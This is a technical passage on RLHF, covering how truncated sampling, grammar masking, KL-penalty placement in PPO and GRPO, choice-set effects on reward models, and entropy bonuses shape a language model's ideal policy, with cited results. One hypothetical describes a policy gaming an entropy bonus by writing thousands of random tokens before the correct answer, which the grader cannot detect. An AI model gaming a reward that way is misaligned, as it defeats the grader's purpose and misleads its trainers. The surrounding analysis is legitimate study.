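Common methods for generating text from a language model rescale its probabilities token by token. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens at each step. Top-p sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability is at least p. Grammar-constrained decoding, which developers use to get valid code or data files, removes every token that can't lead to a valid output. All three then rescale the probabilities of the remaining tokens to sum to one.

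This divides a surviving response's original probability by the share of probability kept at each step. A response that passes through heavily cut steps therefore becomes more likely relative to one that doesn't. If the cuts remove 10% of the probability at each of 20 steps along one response and nothing along another, the odds of the first against the second grow by a factor of 8.2.

In the two-prefix example, truncating the policy after training would do no harm, because the trained policy already begins with A twice as often as with B, and the bad ending has only 0.002% of the probability after B. The odds become even only if the developer truncates the reference before training toward it. Truncation after training noticeably distorts the odds only if it removes text that the trained policy would write fairly often.

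In *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) compare rescaling probabilities token by token (local) with rescaling them over complete texts (global). They prove that for some models the KL divergence between the two resulting distributions grows in proportion to the maximum length. For top-p sampling with p = 0.9, the divergence is at most about 0.105 per token.

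Exact global rescaling is impractical because it requires a sum over every possible text. Gareev and colleagues approximated it by generating many texts with local rescaling, then accepting or rejecting each one according to how much the local method distorted its probability. They tested Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, using an automatic score for how closely a collection of texts resembles human writing. The local method did better in most settings. For the largest model at p = 0.9, it scored 0.51, compared with 0.11 for the global method.

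They suggest that global rescaling favors both short texts, because every extra token lowers a text's probability, and repetitive texts, because language models often give them high probability. Local rescaling partly offsets both tendencies. So preserving a model's odds is desirable only if those odds are good. The Pythia models were not trained with reinforcement learning, and the results might differ for a policy whose odds already include a reward for quality.

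The distortion can be much larger with a grammar, because a grammar may forbid text that the model would write often. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model writes five random bits and the grammar allows only 00000 and strings that begin with 1. These 17 strings are equally likely under the model, so each should have probability 1/17. But token-by-token masking produces 00000 half the time, because the first bit is still 0 half the time and the remaining bits must then be 0.

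The ideal correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model, sampling without the constraint after that token, would produce a valid string. Here that chance is 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1, which restores the correct odds of 1 to 16. If valid strings have reward 0 and invalid ones minus infinity, the chance equals exp(V/β), where V is the soft value of the prefix ending in that token.

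Calculating this chance exactly is usually impossible, so Özgü and colleagues train a small model to estimate it from 1,000 sample outputs per grammar, using information the grammar-checking software already tracks. Averaged over their grammars, this reduced the KL divergence from the correct distribution by a factor of four to five compared with ordinary masking, and generation took at most 25% longer.

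### Truncation during training

Developers also truncate sampling during reinforcement learning, which does change the set of responses the policy can produce. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes sampling training responses with top-p or top-k and applying the same truncation to the policy being trained, so that the sampling policy and the trained policy choose among the same tokens. If the KL penalty uses the full reference, the ideal odds between the surviving responses stay the same, but if it uses a reference that is truncated and rescaled at each token, the odds shift as they did in the two-prefix example. The experiments in *Stale but Stable* (2026) avoid the issue by sampling from the full vocabulary.

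Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, train a model on responses that it generates under a grammar, but calculate the rewards and the penalty with unmasked probabilities, because rescaling could give a valid response a high probability even if the model gave its tokens low probabilities. This keeps the reference fixed, so the penalty still reflects how unlikely each response is under the full reference. On three tasks, the trained models scored an average of 9.8 points higher than untrained ones under the same grammar, though this measures the effect of the whole method, not just the choice of probabilities.

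Removing only extremely unlikely tokens has a much smaller effect. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu et al., 2025) removes a token if its probability is less than about two millionths of the most likely token's, and rescales the rest. It does this because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model calculate slightly different probabilities, and errors on rare tokens can make training collapse. In the two-prefix example, the ideal policy's bad ending is just likely enough to be kept. With a reward of −13 it would be removed, but this would change the odds by less than one part in a million.

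### When the menu changes the reward

So far, the rewards have been fixed. But the options that people see when they compare answers can affect what the reward model learns.

Xu and colleagues give an example of the red-bus/blue-bus problem in the training data. There are two kinds of answer. Of the people asked, 60% like the first kind and 40% like the second, and nobody cares which answer of their preferred kind they get. If people choose between one answer of each kind, the reward model scores the popular answer higher by log 1.5, or 0.41. If a near-copy of the popular answer is added, its supporters split between the two versions, and the choices become 30%, 30% and 40%. Because the standard reward model assumes that choices follow the softmax formula, it now scores the unpopular answer 0.29 higher than either version of the popular one.

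The reward model ranks the two kinds of answer in the wrong order when the popular kind's share of the answers, in sets that contain both kinds, is larger than its share of supporters. For example, if each set has four answers from a model that produces the popular kind 80% of the time, that kind makes up 66% of the answers in mixed sets, so 60% support isn't enough for the reward model to rank it higher. With pairs, its share of a mixed set is always half, so the reward model ranks the kind that the majority prefers higher.

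In simulations with larger sets, RLHF produced models that almost always wrote unpopular answers. The result is this extreme because the simulations reduce the KL penalty's relative weight as the data accumulate. At a fixed β = 1, a reward advantage of 0.29 would raise the odds of an unpopular answer by only a third relative to the reference.

Xu and colleagues also tested a real reward model on answers to the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 wrote short answers and GPT-4 wrote more informative ones. GPT-4 also simulated the human judges, who chose an informative answer about 70% of the time. When the researchers trained the reward model on pairs, it picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test cases. When they trained it on sets of one short answer and three informative ones, its accuracy fell below 50%, and it tended to score the short answers higher. They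 report similar results for other prompts.

Pairwise comparisons prevent this failure, but a third option can still reverse the result if people disagree. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people choosing a favorite color. Three prefer blue to red, and two prefer red to blue. When green is added, the first three rank it last, and the other two rank it between red and blue. Nobody has changed their mind about red and blue, but red now wins 70% of its comparisons and blue only 60%. The standard reward model ranks options by their average win rate, so it puts red first.

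They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons. When the colors were red and blue, standard RLHF produced a policy that almost always answered "blue". When green was added, the policy almost always answered "red". A strong KL penalty would soften this reversal. With unlimited data and equal comparisons of every pair, the reward model would score blue 0.41 higher than red before green is added, and red 0.31 higher than blue afterward. If the reference gives red and blue equal probability, the ideal odds at β = 1 go from 1.5:1 for blue to 1.4:1 for red. At β = 0.1, they go from 58:1 for blue to 21:1 for red.

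Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose a different target, the maximal lottery, which is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats, on average, in head-to-head majority votes. A majority prefers blue to each of the other colors, so the maximal lottery puts all its probability on blue. A policy trained toward this target answered "blue" whether or not green was an option.

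One could defend the switch to red, since nobody ranks red last and two of the five rank blue last. But if the majority should decide which of two responses is better, standard RLHF can favor the wrong one even with unlimited pairwise data. In both papers, the odds formula for the ideal policy still holds, and the odds change because the learned rewards change.

### Ten paraphrases

In Pitis's example of ten paraphrases and one different answer, the softmax policy wrote a paraphrase 91% of the time. The ideal RLHF policy avoids this if the reference policy already splits its probability evenly between the two ideas. If the reference gives each paraphrase 5% and the different answer 50%, the ideal policy keeps these probabilities because the rewards are equal, so it expresses each idea half the time.

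More generally, the ideal policy expresses an idea with probability proportional to

(the idea's total reference probability) × (the average of exp(r/β) over its wordings)

where the average is weighted by the reference. The number of wordings doesn't appear, so a new wording can be as harmless as the earlier clones that took their reference probability from the action they copied.

Language models plausibly have this property to some extent, because they learn from text how often people express each idea, and an extra way to phrase an idea doesn't make people express it more often. But the reference's balance between ideas isn't guaranteed to be good, and if the reference gives the paraphrases 91%, the ideal policy will too.

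Xu and colleagues show what can happen without this protection in inclusive learning, which trains a model's own probabilities to match people's choices. In their example, it makes each popular answer 1.5 times as likely as each unpopular one. With ten answers of each kind, the model writes a popular answer 60% of the time, as intended. With ten popular answers and 100 unpopular ones, this drops to 13%, even though people still compare answers in pairs. Inclusive learning also includes a KL penalty, but the penalty has little influence when there is enough data.

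Even with a well-balanced reference, an idea can gain probability when the rewards of its wordings vary. Suppose half of the ten paraphrases have reward 2 and half have reward 0, while the different answer has reward 1. Both ideas have an average reward of 1, but at β = 1 the ideal policy writes a paraphrase 61% of the time. At β = 0.1, it almost always does. If the variation is only error in the reward model, the policy writes the idea whose wordings are scored least consistently more often.

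Adding an entropy bonus to the KL penalty partly brings back the problem with paraphrases. With both terms, the ideal policy is proportional to

π_ref(y|x)^(β/(α+β)) × exp(r(x, y)/(α+β))

The exponent on the reference policy is now below 1, which favors ideas split among many wordings. If α = β, the combined probability of the ten 5% paraphrases rises from 50% to 76%, even though every response has the same reward.

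## Do actual language-model training methods contain the effect?

The ideal RLHF policy maximizes an expected return that includes the KL penalty on every token, and PPO-based RLHF trains toward that objective. Many newer recipes use GRPO, which applies the penalty so that penalties on later tokens don't count against earlier ones, and some recipes have no penalty. In both cases, a prefix has no soft value. The model learns only how much reward tends to follow the prefix, as with SACLite, whose critic leaves out entropy.

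### Reward or loss

In the PPO version, developers subtract the penalty from the reward at each token. PPO also trains a critic to predict the total of these penalized rewards from each prefix onward, so the critic's predictions include later penalties.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several responses to each prompt and scores each one as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The KL penalty is a separate term in the loss.

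A response of two tokens, a₁ and a₂, is enough to show the difference. Let r be the reward for the pair, and let

ℓ₁ = log( π(a₁) / π_ref(a₁) )

ℓ₂ = log( π(a₂|a₁) / π_ref(a₂|a₁) )

The average of ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ over the model's responses is the KL divergence from the reference. Training samples a response, then raises or lowers the probability of each token according to a weight. If the penalty is part of the reward, the first token's weight is r − βℓ₁ − βℓ₂, because everything in that total follows from the choice of a₁. Averaged over second tokens, this is

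E[r | a₁] − β KL₂(a₁) − βℓ₁

where KL₂(a₁) is the divergence at the second token, given a₁. The first two terms are the value of the prefix a₁ with the later penalty included. Once the model chooses its second tokens optimally, they equal the soft value.

If the penalty is in the loss, the software takes the sampled response as given and differentiates each token's penalty separately. The derivative of the second penalty changes how the model picks a₂ after a₁, but not how often it picks a₁. The first token's weight becomes

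E[r | a₁] − β × (a term that depends only on a₁)

and KL₂(a₁) has disappeared. (All tokens share the network's parameters, so an update for one can shift the others, but that is a side effect and not a response to the later penalty.) Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, prove this for responses of any length and for a broad family of penalties. The later penalties are missing even if the model trains only on fresh samples of its own.

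An entropy bonus works the same way. Suppose token A leads to one response, token B leads to two, all three responses have reward 1, and α = 1. With the bonus in the reward, B is worth 1 + log 2, so the model begins with B twice as often as with A. With the bonus in the loss, the model still splits evenly between B's two responses, but it begins with A and B equally often.

### What each version does to the two-prefix example

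Developers can't sum over every possible response, so they estimate the KL divergence from sampled tokens. The K1 estimate for a token is ℓ. The K3 estimate is u − 1 − log u, where u is the token's reference probability divided by its current probability. GRPO uses K3, which is never negative and is usually less noisy than K1. Both estimates are correct on average, but differentiating either one gives the wrong gradient.

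In the earlier two-prefix example, A always ends well, while the reference ends badly half the time after B. The table shows where training would settle at β = 1 if it worked perfectly. It leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| Penalty | First token's weight | Odds of A against B |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | r − βℓ₁ − βℓ₂ | 2 to 1 |
| Exact KL in the loss | r − βℓ₁ | 1.0002 to 1 |
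| K3 in the loss | r − β(1 − u₁) | 1.59 to 1 |
| K1 in the loss | r − β | not determined |
| None | r | not determined |

Only the first row gives the ideal odds of 2 to 1. With the exact KL in the loss, the model learns to avoid the bad ending after B, but the penalty for doing so doesn't count against B.

Putting K3 in the loss brings the odds closer to 2 to 1, but for a different reason. Its gradient is that of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), which penalizes the model for giving too little probability to anything the reference does. The model therefore keeps writing the bad ending about 4% of the time after B, compared with 0.002% under the ideal policy, and these bad endings lower B's value. At β = 0.05 the model writes the bad ending only about 0.2% of the time after B, but the odds are still about 1.6 to 1 because the weaker penalty also makes the first choice more sensitive to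 reward.

K1 in the loss subtracts the same β from every token's weight. The subtraction cancels on average, so training is the same as with no penalty, plus some noise. Without a penalty, A is as good as B's good ending, so any split between them is optimal.

### Experiments with the penalty in both places

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on math problems with K1 or K3, in the reward or the loss. K1 in the loss made training unstable in several runs. K3 in the reward led to full or partial collapse at all four values of β, from 0.05 to 1. The other two combinations were stable, and K1 in the reward did better. These are its average relative gains over K3 in the loss at β = 0.05:

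| Model | Math tests | College science tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

This favors putting the penalty in the reward, but it doesn't show that the later penalties are the reason. K1 in the reward also gives the correct gradient for each token's own penalty, which K3 in the loss doesn't. Separating the two explanations would require a run with the exact KL in the loss.

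A stronger penalty generally lowered scores. In a further test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, training without a penalty worked best. The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where the model learns from responses generated by older versions of itself. Some of these runs were unstable without a penalty, and adding either K1 to the reward or K3 to the loss stabilized them.

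Yao and colleagues found that putting the penalty in the reward made GRPO collapse on all three models they tried. Their result probably differs from Shah and colleagues' because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, while the methods Shah and colleagues used subtract an average but don't divide. When the penalty is in the reward, it changes both the average and the standard deviation, and every token in a response is penalized equally.

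The remedy that Yao and colleagues propose, FRPO, first computes GRPO's usual score from the reward alone. It then subtracts from each token's score β times the sum of ℓ from that token to the end of the response. This restores the missing blame without a critic, and takes about ten lines of code. They trained on roughly 12,000 math problems and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct. Averaged over their six benchmarks, the results in percent are:

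| Model | No KL | KL in the loss | FRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |

FRPO has a large advantage only for the biggest model, and the ordinary loss term did better for the middle-sized one. Benchmark scores also can't show whether a model has begun to avoid prefixes after which the reference model often makes mistakes, as a soft value predicts it will.

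Even FRPO's target isn't exactly the ideal RLHF policy. When answers are either right or wrong and the model gets a fraction p of them right, Yao and colleagues show that GRPO's normalization multiplies the reward's influence by 1/√(p(1 − p)). FRPO's penalty isn't rescaled, so a given β acts like β/2 on a prompt the model solves half the time and like β/10 on one it solves once in a hundred attempts.

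### Which recipes keep the penalty

Recently published training recipes differ in whether and how they use a KL penalty. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to reason with tools, includes a KL term in its GRPO objective but sets the coefficient to 0. *Planner-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Deep Research with Structure-Aware Reward* (2026) keeps the term in the objective and contrasts this with RLHF's per-token penalty in the reward. Shah and colleagues note that the developers of the DAPO recipe argue against any KL penalty because it limits exploration and uses memory, and that the Prime-RL software library seems to have removed its KL term. A handful of papers can't establish a trend, and they are weak evidence of what the largest labs do.

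DeepSeek has kept the KL penalty, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) subtracts as a K3 term outside the reward. The report's formula treats a response as a single action by comparing the probabilities of whole responses. Taken literally, this would make the update to early tokens depend on later ones, unlike the token-by-token version that Yao and colleagues analyze.

*DeepSeek-V3.2* corrects the K3 estimate by multiplying it by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. Differentiating the product cancels the terms in u and leaves ℓ, which corresponds to the table's second row, the exact KL in the loss. The correction fixes each token's own penalty but leaves out the penalties on later tokens.

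You can't tell from a method's name where its penalty goes. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes GRPO with the penalty in the reward, and the VeRL training library lets developers choose where to put it. The paper also points out that a penalty in the reward adds up over tokens. A passage of reasoning can incur hundreds of penalties, while the decision to stop or try again incurs only one.

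### Sampling masks during training

DeepSeek-V3.2 applies top-p and top-k masks during training. These masks could shift the ideal policy's odds between two prefixes if the developer also rescaled the reference token by token, because they remove a later penalty. With the exact KL in the loss, however, the first token's weight never included that penalty, so masking the bad ending in the two-prefix example only moves the odds from 1.0002:1 to 1:1, whether or not the developer rescales the reference.

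*DeepSeek-V3.2* also uses another kind of mask, which drops whole responses from the loss. DeepSeek generates a large batch of responses and splits it over several updates, so by the later updates the model differs from the version that generated them. The mask drops a response if it scored below its group's average and the model has since moved too far from that earlier version. DeepSeek found that this stabilized some training runs that were otherwise unstable. This mask doesn't change which tokens the model can choose.

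### An entropy bonus over 150,000 tokens

With an entropy bonus, no reference policy keeps bad tokens improbable, so the size of the vocabulary matters a great deal. With 150,000 tokens, entropy can reach log 150,000, or 11.9 nats per token (a nat is the unit of entropy under natural logarithms). Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *TRE*, use a coefficient of 0.001 and allow up to 8,192 tokens for a math answer. If the bonus counted toward the return, a response could earn up to

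0.001 × 11.9 × 8,192 ≈ 98

while a correct answer earns 1. The best policy would then be to write about 8,000 random tokens and end with the correct answer. Making the last ten tokens predictable would forfeit only 0.12 of the bonus and gain the whole reward, since the grader looks only at the final answer.

Nothing like this happened. The bonus changed the smaller model's accuracy on math problems from 57.0% to 56.6%. One reason may be that training never finds such a strange policy. A simpler reason is that Huang and colleagues put the bonus in the loss, where it makes each token more random without rewarding the model for writing more tokens or for reaching prefixes where randomness loses little reward. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) likewise adds the average entropy per token to the GRPO objective. With a coefficient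 of 0.001 and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that term can't exceed 0.012, however long the response.

Actual entropy is far below the maximum, but it could still matter if it counted toward the return. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) describes one experiment that aims to keep a version of the entropy between 0.15 and 0.24 nats per token, with an initial coefficient of 0.002. At that coefficient and 0.2 nats per token, a response of the maximum length, 3,072 tokens, would receive a bonus of 1.2, slightly more than the reward for a correct answer.

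Even when the entropy bonus is in the loss, its coefficient is hard to choose. Jin and colleagues note that a large coefficient makes entropy rise rapidly and a small one has no effect. They tested an adaptive version that applies the bonus only when entropy falls below its level before training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored higher on the AIME 2024 math competition after training with this version than after training without a bonus. Like Soft Actor-Critic's self-adjusting temperature, the adaptive version uses the bonus as a training aid.

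### Shen's bound and the test with 100,000 actions

Shen's theorem limits how much reward a model can lose by training with an entropy bonus. One part of the limit shrinks as training converges. The other is

λ (H log |A| − log N)

where λ is the coefficient, H the maximum length, |A| the size of the vocabulary and N the number of optimal responses. This resembles the earlier bound on the log-sum-exp, α log n, with every possible response as an action and a discount for having many optimal ones. With Huang and colleagues' settings and a single optimal response, it comes to the same 98.

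A model that can earn at most 1 can't lose more than 1, so a limit of 98 neither shows that the bonus does harm nor rules it out. The theorem also counts entropy toward the return, and Shen's gradient formula credits each token with the entropy of all later tokens. In Shen's language-model experiments, the bonuses are instead terms in the loss.

Shen then ran a small simulation with 100,000 actions and a single step. Between 1 and 15 of the actions were optimal and gave a reward of 1, another 500 gave 0.2, and the rest gave nothing. Shen imitated a pretrained model by starting the policy with somewhat higher average scores for the optimal actions and for 500 random ones. Over 20 runs for each setting, the entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal, but not when 5 or 1 were.

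Shen attributes this to the bias in the theorem, but that bias is tiny here. With coefficients between 0.0005 and 0.0007, the bonus could lower the reward by at most 0.0081, and the exact soft-optimal policy would almost always take an optimal action. The problem must therefore arise during learning. When there is one optimal action, only about one in 580 batches of 64 samples initially contains it, and a bonus that spreads probability over all 100,000 actions does little to make it appear more often.

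Shen's remedy, AEnt, computes entropy only over the more likely tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. In the simulation it kept between 0.3% and 2% of the actions, and it helped even when few actions were optimal. On language models it kept 67% or 75% of the vocabulary. Keeping 67% of 150,000 tokens lowers the maximum entropy only from 11.9 to 11.5, so the lower maximum can't explain much of the benefit.

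Shen did find some benefit after training three models on math problems and testing each on six benchmarks. The ordinary bonus raised the average score by less than 1 point over GRPO, and AEnt raised it by 1.8 to 2.9 points. For two of the models, these figures use the checkpoint with the best test score for each method, which may inflate all the scores.

In one run with a constant coefficient, entropy rose sharply and responses became longer and more repetitive. Shen suggests that responses grew longer because a less certain model tends to keep going. Rewarding an agent for entropy on every token would also lengthen responses, just as it led Soft Actor-Critic agents to put off ending an episode, but an entropy bonus in the loss doesn't create that incentive.

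### Longer responses and the leak into bad tokens

Huang and colleagues argue that the entropy bonus moves a little probability from each good token to the vast number of bad ones. If a fraction ε of the probability at each step goes to tokens that ruin the answer, a response of T tokens contains none of them with probability (1 − ε)ᵀ. When ε is one in 10,000, 95% of 512-token responses avoid these tokens, compared with only 44% of 8,192-token responses.

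They tested this by varying the maximum length for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. On math problems with a limit of 512 tokens, bonus coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 improved accuracy. At 4,096 tokens and above, every coefficient they tried reduced it. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target. With a limit of 32 tokens, small bonuses again helped, but a coefficient of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 30.0 percentage points. With 512 tokens, that coefficient lowered accuracy by 64.1 points, from plain PPO's 64.12% to roughly zero.

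The collapse occurred with a coefficient ten times the one in Huang and colleagues' main comparison, where the loss on the same task was 0.9 points. The simple survival argument also can't fully explain the test scores, because they used top-p sampling with p = 0.7 at test time, which discards a thin tail of bad tokens. The leak must have either been large or caused the harm during training, when they sampled from the full vocabulary and a ruined response received no reward.

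These experiments show probability leaking to bad tokens. Under an exact soft optimum, bad tokens with total probability p raise a state's value by −α log(1 − p). But neither Shen nor Huang and colleagues measured the value of a prefix or checked whether models came to prefer prefixes with more possible continuations. With the bonus in the loss, the two-token derivation gives no reason to expect that preference.

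Huang and colleagues propose trust region entropy (TRE), which rewards randomness only among the most plausible tokens. One version uses the two most likely tokens, and the other uses the smallest set with 99% of the probability. Both versions multiply the entropy by log |A| divided by the logarithm of the number of tokens in the set. When the set has at least two tokens, this makes the largest possible bonus the same as for ordinary entropy. The comparison is informative because the methods then differ in where they move probability, not in the maximum bonus. KL-Cov, an earlier method in the comparison, puts a strong KL penalty on the tokens that do most to reduce entropy. The table shows accuracy in percent, with a coefficient of 0.001 for the three entropy methods.

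| Method | Math, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B | Math, 7B | Countdown, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 57.0 | 64.1 | 73.5 | 72.4 |
| Ordinary entropy bonus | 56.6 | 63.2 | 73.7 | 72.6 |
| KL-Cov | 58.2 | 66.5 | 73.8 | 73.4 |
| TRE, top two tokens | 58.3 | 66.3 | 74.3 | 74.8 |
| TRE, 99% of probability | 58.3 | 67.0 | 74.3 | 75.3 |

The gains are modest, about one point on math. Widening the set of tokens made the smaller model worse at Countdown, which fits the leak explanation. Its accuracy fell from 66.3% to 65.0% when the set grew from two tokens to ten, and from 67.0% to 65.7% when the set grew from covering 99% of the probability to 99.9%.
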